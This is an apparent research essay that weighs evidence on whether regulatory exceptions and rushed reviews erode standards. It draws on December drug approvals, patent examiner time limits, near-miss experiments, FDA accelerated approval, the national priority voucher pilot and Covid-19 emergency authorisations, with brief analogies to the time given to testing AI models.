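They then counted reports of side effects, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send to regulators. Drugs approved in the United States in December had about 23% more reports than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year, though the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 51%. In the European Union, December drugs had 18% more reports, with an interval of 6% to 32%. The excess was larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December.

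The December excess did not shrink when Cohen and colleagues controlled for each drug's sales in the United States. They added this control because a popular safe drug can generate more reports than a dangerous one that few people take. They also checked whether December's drugs were more chemically novel, and so perhaps harder to judge, and found that they were not.

A third check tested whether companies that expected a sloppy review in December timed their applications to fall due then. The researchers calculated each drug's due date by adding six or ten months to its application date, then looked at drugs due in December. These had no more side-effect reports than others, and if anything slightly fewer, which is evidence against such timing. But the result is also more awkward for the claim that December reviews are worse than the researchers acknowledge. If that claim is right, drugs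 due in December should also look somewhat worse, because more of them would presumably get their decision that month. The interval is wide, from about 41% fewer reports to 31% more, so the test settles little either way.

Another problem is that the method can evidently produce effects where there should be none. FDA reviewers have no reason to rush to finish work before Lunar New Year, so drugs approved in America the week before it should look normal. They do on total reports, but an appendix table shows that they had about 67% more reports of deaths, a statistically significant excess. One reason for this result may be that a drug for several diseases appears several times in the data, while the standard errors allow only for similarities within each disease. That probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

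Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. To get the lower figure, they multiply 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 adverse event reports per drug, treat 20% of those reports as excess, and assume that 7.6% of the excess reports are deaths. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm. The calculation also leaves out patients who benefited from earlier approval, as they acknowledge. I would not put much weight on the estimate.

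The evidence for a December surge in drug approvals is solid. Harm from the surge is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Neither finding shows that exceptions lead to more exceptions. The surge was largest in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December, which looks more like catching up on a backlog than like a habit that grows each time it goes unpunished. The main comparisons also pool several decades, so they could not show whether the surge was growing over time.

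### Patent examiners who get less time

Patent review provides the strongest evidence that less time changes a reviewer's decision, although nobody's safety is at stake. American patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application. The patent office sets their time allowance by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion to a higher grade cuts it by 10% to 15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows the same examiners as promotions reduce their time per application.

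Their data covered more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. Between the lowest and highest grades they compared, an examiner's time fell by roughly half, and the share of applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points from a base of about two-thirds.

Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions. They made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write because the examiner has to explain why combining several earlier documents was an obvious step. Frakes and Wasserman then checked whether the same inventions were patented in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Inventions that examiners approved after a promotion were less likely to be patented there than those they approved before it, which suggests that the extra patents were worse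 than average.

Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners were not simply getting easier cases, which is a big advantage over the drug studies. Experience is harder to rule out, because examiners gain it as they rise, and someone who has read a thousand applications may be quicker to see that an invention deserves a patent. To address this, Frakes and Wasserman compared promotions and pay rises that cut the hours allotted for review with those that did not. They also found, in some versions of the analysis, that grant rates drifted down as an examiner gained experience within a grade, then jumped at the promotion. They still warn, in notes to a chart of their results, that separating promotion from experience is very difficult, especially in the lower grades, where examiners rarely stay long.

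Whether time pressure leads to wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals depends on who has the burden of proof. American law presumes that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse is supposed to grant it. If applicants had to prove their case, a hurried examiner might refuse more often. An AI company that plans to launch on a set date unless its testers find a serious problem follows the same rule as the patent office. Cutting the testers' time should produce more releases, even if every tester is honest and the written standard stays the same. A company that required positive evidence of safety before launch would be better protected, because running out of time would delay the launch.

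However, the office imposed the shorter review through a fixed timetable, and neither examiners nor applicants chose it. The study therefore cannot show whether people who may ask for less scrutiny will ask for it more often, as the theories of competition and lobbying predict.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

Near-miss experiments address that question more directly, because they test how people treat a risk that has already been taken without harm. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They suspected that organisations learn little from such events because people count them as successes.

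In their first experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors read about the manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had not investigated a possible design flaw and had skipped a review by other engineers. Participants read one of three versions, which differed only in the outcome. In one, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused trouble after launch, and the spacecraft survived only by luck. In the fhird, the flaw caused the loss of the mission.

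Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and rated both clearly above the one who had lost the spacecraft. The managers had all made the same decisions, so the ratings depended on the outcome. This is discouraging for safety review because the lucky manager's mission had produced direct evidence that the skipped checks mattered, and people with professional experience of spaceflight gave it little weight.

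In a second set of experiments, participants made the choice themselves. They controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather, which might wreck it, or stop and lose time. Those who had learned that the rover had come through similar conditions undamaged were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley attributed this to how dangerous the choice felt. People who knew of the earlier escapes felt safer, though they had not necessarily changed their estimate of the odds of an accident.

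One could defend the drivers' choices, since a clean record is some evidence of lower risk to anyone who doubts the stated odds. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of learning and concluded that it did not fully explain the choices. The objection still applies outside the laboratory, where managers seldom know the true odds.

Random assignment makes these experiments stronger evidence of cause than any of the drug studies. Their weakness is realism, since the spacecraft were imaginary and no participant's career depended on the answer. Real organisations have engineers who may argue back and records of what nearly went wrong, but they also have bosses with schedules, which could make matters worse. In a later overview, Tinsley attributed the failure to learn from near misses partly to bad leadership and partly to more basic psychology, so replacing a reckless manager may not be enough.

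The results support one step in the normalisation of deviance, in which people judge a shortcut favourably when it happens to turn out well, and feel safer about taking the next risk. They don't show the whole sequence, in which each shortcut goes a little further than the last until the exception becomes the usual route. To test that, an experimenter would have to run many rounds, let participants ask to skip a check in each one, and see whether the requests kept rising after uneventful rounds. It would also matter whether, and how far, requests fell after a visible accident.

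None of these studies involved people testing AI models, though such an experiment would be easier to run than one on drugs. A developer can plant the same known flaws in exact copies of a model, then give some teams of testers three days and others three weeks. Comparing the number of flaws each team finds would show how many more are missed in the shorter review. If managers who didn't know how many flaws were planted then had to decide whether to release the model, their decisions would show whether they allowed for the shorter testing time.

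## Follow-up studies of accelerated drug approval

The FDA's record of accelerated approvals is long enough to test for all three signs of erosion. The agency created the route in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, after patient groups demanded access to drugs that companies were still testing. Proving that a drug extends life can take years, so the agency agreed to judge some drugs on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. For cancer, a common surrogate is whether tumours shrink, which doctors can see on a scan within months.

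Some surrogates predict benefits to patients much better than others. Lowering LDL cholesterol reliably predicts fewer heart problems, so the FDA gives ordinary approval to drugs that lower it. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that accelerated approval accepts surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided that the disease is serious and patients have few other treatments. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one, and if it doesn't, the agency can withdraw approval for that use.

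Surrogate measures can also miss harm. The FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay the cancer's growth. Four later trials found no gain in survival, partly because the treatment killed some patients. The FDA withdrew its approval for that use in late 2011, after the manufacturer appealed for about a year.

Accelerated approval saves time mainly before the FDA's review begins, because companies can apply after shorter trials. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Ronnebaum, found that accelerated approval shortened the review of priority drugs by a median of only half a month.

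Once the drug is on sale, the company has little to gain from finishing the confirmatory trial quickly. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* describes a study of prescribing for 29 cancer uses. Prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval, but by only one point after conversion to regular approval. A successful trial therefore adds little to sales, and a failed one could end them. Trials can also be delayed when companies act in good faith, because patients are reluctant to join a trial that might give them the older treatment when their doctor can prescribe the new one, and small companies may run short of money.

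### How many drugs use it

About 10% of new drugs since 1992 have received accelerated approval, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025). Prime Therapeutics, which manages drug benefits for insurers, estimates that the share was about 25% in 2025. Nature's *Accelerated Approvals* lists 11 accelerated approvals that year, and the FDA's drug centre approved 46 new drugs, which is consistent with that estimate.

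A much larger share of new drugs gets some kind of special treatment. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that 33 of 46 new drugs in 2025 (72%) used at least one of four expedited programmes. Two of these, fast track and breakthrough therapy, mainly give companies more help from FDA staff during development. Priority review shortens the wait for a decision. Accelerated approval, which has not become the norm, is the only one that lets a company sell a drug while it still has to prove that patients benefit.

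Accelerated approval has still become much more common. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 approvals from June 1992 to December 2024, including new uses of drugs already on sale. The study that AJMC describes found 206 from 2013 onwards. These figures imply about 17 a year since 2013 and seven a year before, though the two teams may have counted slightly differently.

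A single year's share is weak evidence of the trend. Pink Sheet's *Swift Pace Of Accelerated Approval Submissions Suggests Strong Constituency* (2020) put the share at 7.8% in 2019 and above 14% in the first part of 2020. Those percentages also include new uses of old drugs, so they aren't comparable with the 25% for 2025.

Part of the growth comes from a change in the drugs companies develop. Cancer drugs account for about 80% of accelerated approvals, and Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that favors the programme, links the jump in 2013 partly to new drugs aimed at particular mutations. Ronnebaum found that treatments for rare diseases were 2.2 times as likely as others to get accelerated approval. But Friends of Cancer Research also mentions wider acceptance of surrogates and the FDA's growing familiarity with the route. Those are changes in how reviewers judge drugs, not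 in the drugs themselves, and the available counts don't show how much of the growth comes from each.

### Trials that companies still owe

Most accelerated approvals eventually become regular ones, but the proportion depends heavily on which drugs are counted and how long ago the FDA approved them.

| Approvals | Number | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, 1992–2024 (Friends of Cancer Research) | 344 | 54% | 13% | 32% |
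| Non-cancer, 2013–2024 (AJMC) | 50 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

An open case isn't necessarily overdue. Of the 110 open cases in the larger group, 87 were less than five years old. The other 23, or 7% of all approvals, had been open for five years or more. The non-cancer drugs look worse. Their makers had planned to submit the confirmatory trials after a median of 4.6 years, but about a quarter of the open cases were at least six and a half years old.

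The best direct evidence of missed deadlines comes from the health department's inspector general, who found in 2022 that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were past the trials' original completion dates, by more than a year and a half on average. Those 35 were about one in eight of all the accelerated approvals the FDA had granted by the end of 2021. Most companies had either finished their trials or still had time.

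A few cases have lasted far longer. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack a protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. Exondys 51 produced less than 1%. Its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory results and was still selling the drug a decade later, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

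Drugs with late confirmatory trials may also be worse than the rest. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* reports on 102 cancer uses that moved from accelerated to regular approval. The move took a median of 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer, and 3.7 years otherwise. A strong effect shows up sooner in a trial, and a company that expects poor results has less reason to hurry. The open cases may therefore turn out worse than the finished ones.

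The FDA has acted against some failed drugs. It withdrew approval for six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and for 25 more by early 2026. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that this push began before Congress strengthened the agency's powers in late 2022. If the agency had only grown more tolerant of weak drugs, withdrawals should have become rarer.

### Why recent conversions look faster

Ronnebaum found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 45.9 months for 1992 to 2014 and 33.6 months for 2015 to 2025. The averages were 57.0 and 37.8 months. These figures cover only drugs that had already converted, so they may overstate how much faster companies now meet their follow-up duties.

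The periods appear to refer to the year of accelerated approval. If so, a drug approved in January 2022 could enter the comparison only if it converted to regular approval within four years, and one that needs seven years isn't counted yet. Nearly all the slow drugs from the 1990s have had time to convert, and they raise the earlier figure.

A rough calculation suggests this could explain almost the whole difference. Suppose conversion times have not changed and average 57 months, with most drugs taking between two and seven years and a few taking much longer (a gamma distribution with a shape of 2). If the FDA grants approvals evenly from 2015 to 2025, the drugs that have converted by the end of 2025 will have taken an average of about 39 months and a median of about 35. Both are close to the real figures.

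Companies' plans give mixed evidence. Companies with accelerated approvals from 2021 to 2025 expect to complete their trials after a median of 47.4 months, no sooner than companies did for the older drugs. But Friends of Cancer Research found that the planned time for confirmatory trials has steadily fallen in recent years. Companies set these dates at approval, so unfinished cases don't distort them, although a planned date may slip. A better test would compare the share of drugs from each period that had a verdict within five years, using only drugs that the FDA approved at least five years ago.

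Some real improvement is plausible because starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. In the study Healio describes, drugs whose trials were already under way at accelerated approval converted to regular approval after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Companies with more money or stronger drugs may be more likely to start early, so the early start probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

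### Ordinary approval on weaker evidence

The strongest evidence that accelerated approval has weakened drug review comes from drugs that received regular approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study by Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogate endpoints were regular ones, so the companies did not have to run a confirmatory trial.

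The evidence behind cancer approvals as a whole also changed:

| Evidence for approval | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure was how long patients lived | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Main measure was time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main measure was how many patients' tumours shrank | 10.0% | 42.6% |
| Trial had no comparison group | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Tumour shrinkage predicts survival less well than the time until a cancer grows does, so the shift is towards a weaker surrogate. Shkabari and colleagues think the FDA should use accelerated approval more often, because it at least requires companies to find out later whether the drug works.

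The drugs have changed too, and that may justify some of the shift. Chemotherapy fell from 40% of cancer approvals to 4%, and many newer drugs target a mutation that few patients have, which makes a large trial hard to run. Tumours also rarely shrink on their own, so doctors can often tell without a comparison group that a drug is having an effect, but not whether it helps patients live longer. Survival trials can miss part of a drug's benefit, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. The figures show that the FDA now accepts less direct evidence, but not how much of the change came from pressure on reviewers.

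Conversion to regular approval has also become a less reliable sign that a drug helps. Of 46 cancer drugs granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, the FDA converted 63%, but only 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit (Fortune, 2024). In the study that AJMC describes, ten of the 19 non-cancer conversions relied on surrogates, and seven of the 19 used the same measure as the original approval. A second trial with the same surrogate can show that the first result wasn't due to chance, but it can't show that the surrogate predicts anything patients would notice.

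The FDA often requires only trials that use a surrogate as their main measure. This was true for 23 of the 38 drugs in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, which covers accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2017. In another study, described by Precision Medicine Online, companies were more likely to finish on time when the FDA had set looser requirements. An agency could therefore improve its record on follow-up studies by requiring less of companies.

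Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, also for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is a recent example. In its confirmatory trial, treated children gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and the placebo group gained 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA still converted the accelerated approval to full approval for children who could walk, and added an accelerated approval for those who could not. Patient advocates and carers had argued that improvements on other measures, such as the time a child took to stand up, mattered to them. Several patients later died of liver failure.

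### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, on the grounds that it clears deposits of a protein called beta-amyloid from the brain. The evidence had fallen short of what regular approval requires. Biogen had run two large trials of almost identical design. One suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, and the other found no benefit. The FDA's outside advisers had voted against regular approval.

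Three of the advisers resigned in protest. Regulators normally use a surrogate because nobody yet knows whether patients will benefit. In this case, researchers had already measured whether the drug slowed patients' decline, and the advisers had found the results inadequate. The drug also had serious side effects, and Biogen set its price at $56,000 a year. Supporters of early access could reply that Alzheimer's patients had few alternatives and could not wait for another trial. That is a reasonable argument for taking a risk on an untested drug, but it is weaker here because two large trials had already tested this one.

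Two House committees investigated and raised the possibility that the FDA had misused accelerated approval to get around the ordinary standard. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, announced that it would pay for aducanumab and similar drugs only if further evidence was collected, demanding proof of benefit to patients that the FDA had not required before approval. Biogen has since withdrawn the drug. The affair also prompted the inspector general's study of late trials and helped bring about the 2022 reform.

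Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations about what makes an accelerated approval likely to fail. One warning sign interviewees gave was the use of accelerated approval as a "salvage option" for a drug that could not get full approval. Unlike a trial running late, this weakness is already visible when the agency grants the exception.

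Lecanemab, which clears the same beta-amyloid deposits as aducanumab, received accelerated approval in 2023 and regular approval later that year, after a trial in which it slowed patients' decline by about 27%. That result gives some support to the surrogate, but it can't show that aducanumab helped anyone. Researchers who gathered published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, found three on beta-amyloid that disagreed about how closely clearing it tracks patients' mental abilities. The FDA replied that it considers much more evidence than published meta-analyses.

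### What patients gained

Medicare patients gained an estimated 76,000 years of life from cancer drugs they received between accelerated approval and a final decision, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). The estimate covers about 179,000 patients who received the drugs for 90 different uses from 2012 to 2020. They gained about five months each on average.

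Few patients gained the average amount of life, though. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Only 45% of patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to extend life, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

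The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. For example, when a prescription could have been for several cancers, Naci and colleagues assigned it to one in which the drug extends life. The total also appears to leave out any years lost to drugs that did more harm than good. However, it covers only Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, so it misses any gains among other patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a broader study, which estimated that accelerated cancer approvals had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022.

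Several of the drugs that reached patients sooner were major advances, including early HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda got accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and regular approval a year later. Merck says accelerated approval brought the drug to patients about three years sooner, and it has greatly improved ten-year survival.

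The benefits extend beyond cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that, for 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018, the route brought drugs to patients about four and a half years sooner. Three-quarters of these uses had converted to regular approval. However, one in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and one drug stayed on sale for more than 11 years before the agency withdrew it for lack of evidence that it worked.

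These gains strongly support keeping a fast route, but they give much less reason to let companies finish their trials late, since a patient who gets a good drug early benefits just as much if the company finishes its trial on time. Prompt trials would also have spared some patients from taking drugs that didn't work.

### The national priority voucher

In June 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a much faster form of expedited review. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months for reviewing drugs that serve one of five national priorities, such as affordability or US manufacturing. A voucher doesn't change the legal standard for approval or create a follow-up duty.

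The FDA initially said the pilot would cover no more than five drugs, but it quickly exceeded that limit and had awarded 18 vouchers by January 2026, according to Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*. The total later reached 22. Demand from companies explains only part of this growth, because senior officials also contacted drugmakers to offer vouchers, including some that had not applied. The White House repeatedly announced price cuts by companies at about the same time as they received vouchers.

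FDA staff told Perrone that the deadlines affected the review. Reviewers normally have 60 days to check that an application is complete. Eli Lilly asked them to finish this check in one week for its obesity pill, and the two sides agreed on two weeks. One person involved said that key data on the pill's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA later approved the pill. A health department spokesman declined to discuss the case but said reviewers can adjust their timelines as needed.

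Accounts also differ on who made the decisions. The FDA says approval stays with the usual drug or biologics centre. People familiar with the process told Perrone that a committee of senior leaders voted and staff reviewers had no vote. Two top officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted whether the programme was legal. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *DIA* that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

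Review was still careful in some cases. By January 2026, officials had delayed decisions on two voucher drugs, partly because of safety concerns, including a patient's death. Early on, staff had also sensibly chosen to nominate drugs that they could check quickly.

The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). McGovern cites a November Reuters report that the agency has shelved the pilot and that career scientists again control the timelines for the nine remaining drugs. The health department disputes this and says the FDA is refining the programme after a public hearing. By then, 12 voucher drugs had won approval, several at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have.

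The voucher programme's rapid growth depended on a few senior officials and stopped when the commissioner left. Congress never wrote the programme into law, so the next leaders could let it lapse without repealing anything. Accelerated approval has a legal basis, and a large industry relies on it. It has kept growing under many commissioners. The first voucher approval came in December 2025, so it is too early to tell whether drugs approved through the programme will have more safety problems than others.

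## The record of emergency authorisations in the Covid-19 pandemic

An emergency authorisation, unlike an accelerated approval, lasts only as long as the official declaration behind it. The pandemic tested that limit on a large scale. The FDA seldom issued emergency authorisations before 2020. By 2021 it had issued them for more than 600 medical devices, over ten times the total for all earlier emergencies, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of COVID-19 Tests*.

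### How the route opens and closes

Before the FDA can authorise an individual product for emergency use, the secretary of health, defence or homeland security must determine that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The health secretary must then declare that circumstances justify the emergency use of that type of product, such as tests or drugs.

To authorise a product in an emergency, the FDA must by law find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks (FDLI, *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, 2021). There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative. In guidance quoted by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021), the FDA acknowledges that "may be effective" requires less evidence than the ordinary standard. According to *COVID-19* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, the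 GAO, a company seeking emergency authorisation for a test submits 100 to 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval.

"May be effective" doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The same law therefore allowed the FDA to ask for a large trial of one product and very little data on another.

The FDA can revoke an authorisation when the product no longer meets these criteria, or when revoking it would protect public health. Otherwise the authorisation continues until the health secretary ends the declaration. The Covid declarations stayed in force after the Covid-19 public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, although many people had expected them to end with it. That emergency rested on a different law, which lets the government make grants, sign contracts and investigate a disease. An emergency under that law lapses after 90 days unless the secretary renews it. As FDA's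 *FAQs* explain, a declaration that permits emergency authorisations generally continues until the secretary terminates it. In March 2023 the secretary also amended the finding behind the Covid declarations, so that a significant potential for an emergency was enough to support them.

A temporary authorisation can last for years. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page still lists as current several tests for bird flu and the MERS coronavirus from 2013 and for Ebola from 2014. The agency authorised a test for enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus, in May 2015 and did not announce the end of that authorisation until February 2023, in *Termination of Authorization of Emergency Use of an In Vitro Diagnostic* (2023). Keeping a little-used test ready for the next outbreak may do no harm, but nobody had to show that the test met the ordinary standard.

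### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for certain hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that prepares drugs and vaccines for emergencies, had requested the authorisation. President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, and critics accused the FDA of putting politics before science, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020). Rick Bright, whom the government had moved out of his post at BARDA, objected that some of the imported pills came from factories the FDA had not inspected. The FDA told the Associated Press that it had sampled and tested the pills.

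The authorisation lasted 79 days. BARDA itself asked the FDA to revoke it, citing new evidence that included trial results (Mezher, 2020, *FDA revokes EUA for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine*). The FDA agreed the same day, 15 June, concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work against the virus and that their risks, including heart problems, outweighed any potential benefit.

The exception ended quickly once the evidence turned against it, which is the opposite of erosion. But conditions were unusually favourable. Trials were already running, so results came within weeks. The pills had been donated to a government stockpile, and no company had much to lose. The maker of Avastin, by contrast, fought for about a year to keep one approved use.

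The FDA also ended the emergency use of a more valuable product, Regeneron's antibody drug REGEN-COV, in January 2022 because the drug did not work against new variants. Regeneron was seeking full approval at the time, according to BioPharm International's *What are the next steps for permanent authorization of COVID-19 vaccines*.

The FDA's revocation of the hydroxychloroquine authorisation is good evidence that the agency could correct a mistake. But revocation cannot help patients who have already taken a useless drug, so the case does little to show that "may be effective" was a sufficient standard in the first place.

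### Tests that skipped emergency review

An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection. On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell these tests to certain laboratories without even an emergency authorisation, itself an exception to normal review. A company only had to check its own test and notify the agency.

In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, Shah and Shuren wrote that the FDA adopted the policy because the tests were not meant to diagnose current infections and scientists needed them to learn how far the virus had spread. The policy also limited the tests' use to laboratories with special expertise.

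By the end of April more than 150 antibody tests were on the market without authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. Some performed badly, and some companies falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose Covid-19 or had FDA approval.

Small differences in accuracy matter a lot when few people have had the disease. Suppose 2% of 10,000 people have been infected, and a test detects 95% of those infections. If it wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it gives 190 correct positive results and 196 false ones. If it wrongly flags 10%, it gives 980 false ones, and only about one positive result in six is correct. A company's own check on a few convenient samples could easily miss that difference.

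The FDA reversed the policy after seven weeks. From 4 May, commercial manufacturers had to request emergency authorisation within ten business days. The National Cancer Institute began testing the kits independently. By July 2021 the FDA had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its public list because their makers had not fixed serious problems or had never requested authorisation. One test had been listed for 359 days before the agency declined to authorise it. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and concluded that the agency should authorise such products before they go on sale. MedTech Dive reports that they also blamed government officials for promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

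Tests for current infection went through a similar but stricter arrangement. Laboratories, and later companies, could start using or selling a test while the FDA considered their request, but the agency often took far longer than planned. At the end of September 2021 it had authorised 412 Covid tests of all kinds, and its lists included another 370 that it had not reviewed. The FDA didn't know how many of the 370 were in use. It found problems with the test's design or the studies of its accuracy in 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories.

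FDA officials told GAO that by autumn 2020, with nearly 300 tests authorised, the risks of allowing unreviewed tests had begun to outweigh the benefits. The agency did not move to phase them out until November 2021. The delay was partly outside its control, because the health department had announced in August 2020 that the FDA would no longer require review of tests that laboratories made for their own use. Still, the original reason for the exception, a shortage of tests, had weakened a year before the FDA began to end it.

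The backlog resembles the congestion that queueing theory describes. Developers had submitted nearly 3,400 requests by the end of 2021. The average time to a decision rose from three days to 65, even though the FDA had tripled the staff working on the requests from 60 to 180. Many of them came from ordinary reviews, which at one point left two people in the microbiology division to handle everything unrelated to Covid. Ordinary diagnostic devices waited longer as a result. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that the FDA's decision to accept every request had attracted many poor ones from inexperienced developers.

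Strict review had also done damage. In February 2020 the only authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it was faulty. No other test was available outside that agency until 29 February. Two industry groups told GAO that the authorisation process may have held back testing when it was most needed. The FDA says no other developer sent it clinical data until the end of February, so it is unclear how much sooner testing could have begun. I think the shortage justified allowing some unreviewed tests in March 2020, but not hundreds of them 18 months later.

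GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when it would start and stop allowing unreviewed tests. The FDA issued draft guidance in May 2024, but GAO rated the recommendation only partly addressed in February 2025.

### Vaccines

The vaccine developers saved time mainly by overlapping work that companies usually do in sequence. They began later stages of testing before finishing earlier ones, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They still ran randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

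The FDA also asked for more than the text of the law required. It advised companies not to apply until half of their volunteers had completed two months of follow-up after vaccination, according to *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US*. This delayed the start of the American review while Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. The FDA then reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks, from 20 November to 11 December 2020, and authorised Moderna's vaccine a week later. It gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval on 23 August 2021, just over eight months after the emergency authorisation.

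The vaccine review should be judged by what would have happened if the vaccines had failed, not by their success. The trials would probably have exposed a useless vaccine before anyone outside them received it. By contrast, patients took hydroxychloroquine before the decisive evidence arrived, and laboratories could buy bad antibody tests before the FDA had looked at them. In these cases, the emergency route did worst where the agency dropped its demand for evidence and best where developers gathered most of the usual evidence faster.

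Some of the contrast also comes from differences between the applicants. Pfizer had long experience of drug review, while most of the 237 test developers in the inspector general's survey had never been through an FDA review. The vaccine makers had a great deal of public money and could measure protection quickly because there were so many infections. A developer without those advantages might be unable to gather the same evidence by overlapping stages of development.

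Even the vaccine trials had only two months of follow-up by December 2020, too little to show how long protection would last. A side effect that strikes one person in 100,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 40,000. Full approval came after longer follow-up, but by then millions of people had been vaccinated.

### What became of the authorisations

| Products | Emergency authorisations | What happened to them |
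|---|---|---|
| Covid tests and sample kits | 420 at the end of 2021 | Any still in force end on 26 December 2026 |
| Covid drugs | 23 by July 2023 | By then: 5 fully approved, 13 still in force, 5 revoked or discontinued |
| Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines | 3 | The FDA revoked all three on 27 August 2025 |

*Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency* found that only about one drug in five had moved to full approval, though some had been in use for less than two years. It also found that the United States had permitted significantly more of the 23 drugs than Japan, Britain, the European Union or China. This is weak evidence of American leniency, because the researchers started from a list of drugs that the United States had authorised.

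Some products have moved from emergency authorisation to full approval for only some patients. Pfizer's antiviral pill Paxlovid has full approval for certain adults, but adolescents still receive it under an emergency authorisation, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page.

The vaccine authorisations ended in 2025 because approved vaccines had become available and immunity was widespread. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) states that the decision was not based on safety concerns. But the full approvals are narrower, covering only people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that puts them at high risk. A healthy 40-year-old was therefore no longer covered once the authorisations ended. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented the change as fulfilling a promise to end the Covid emergency, according to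 RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2025).

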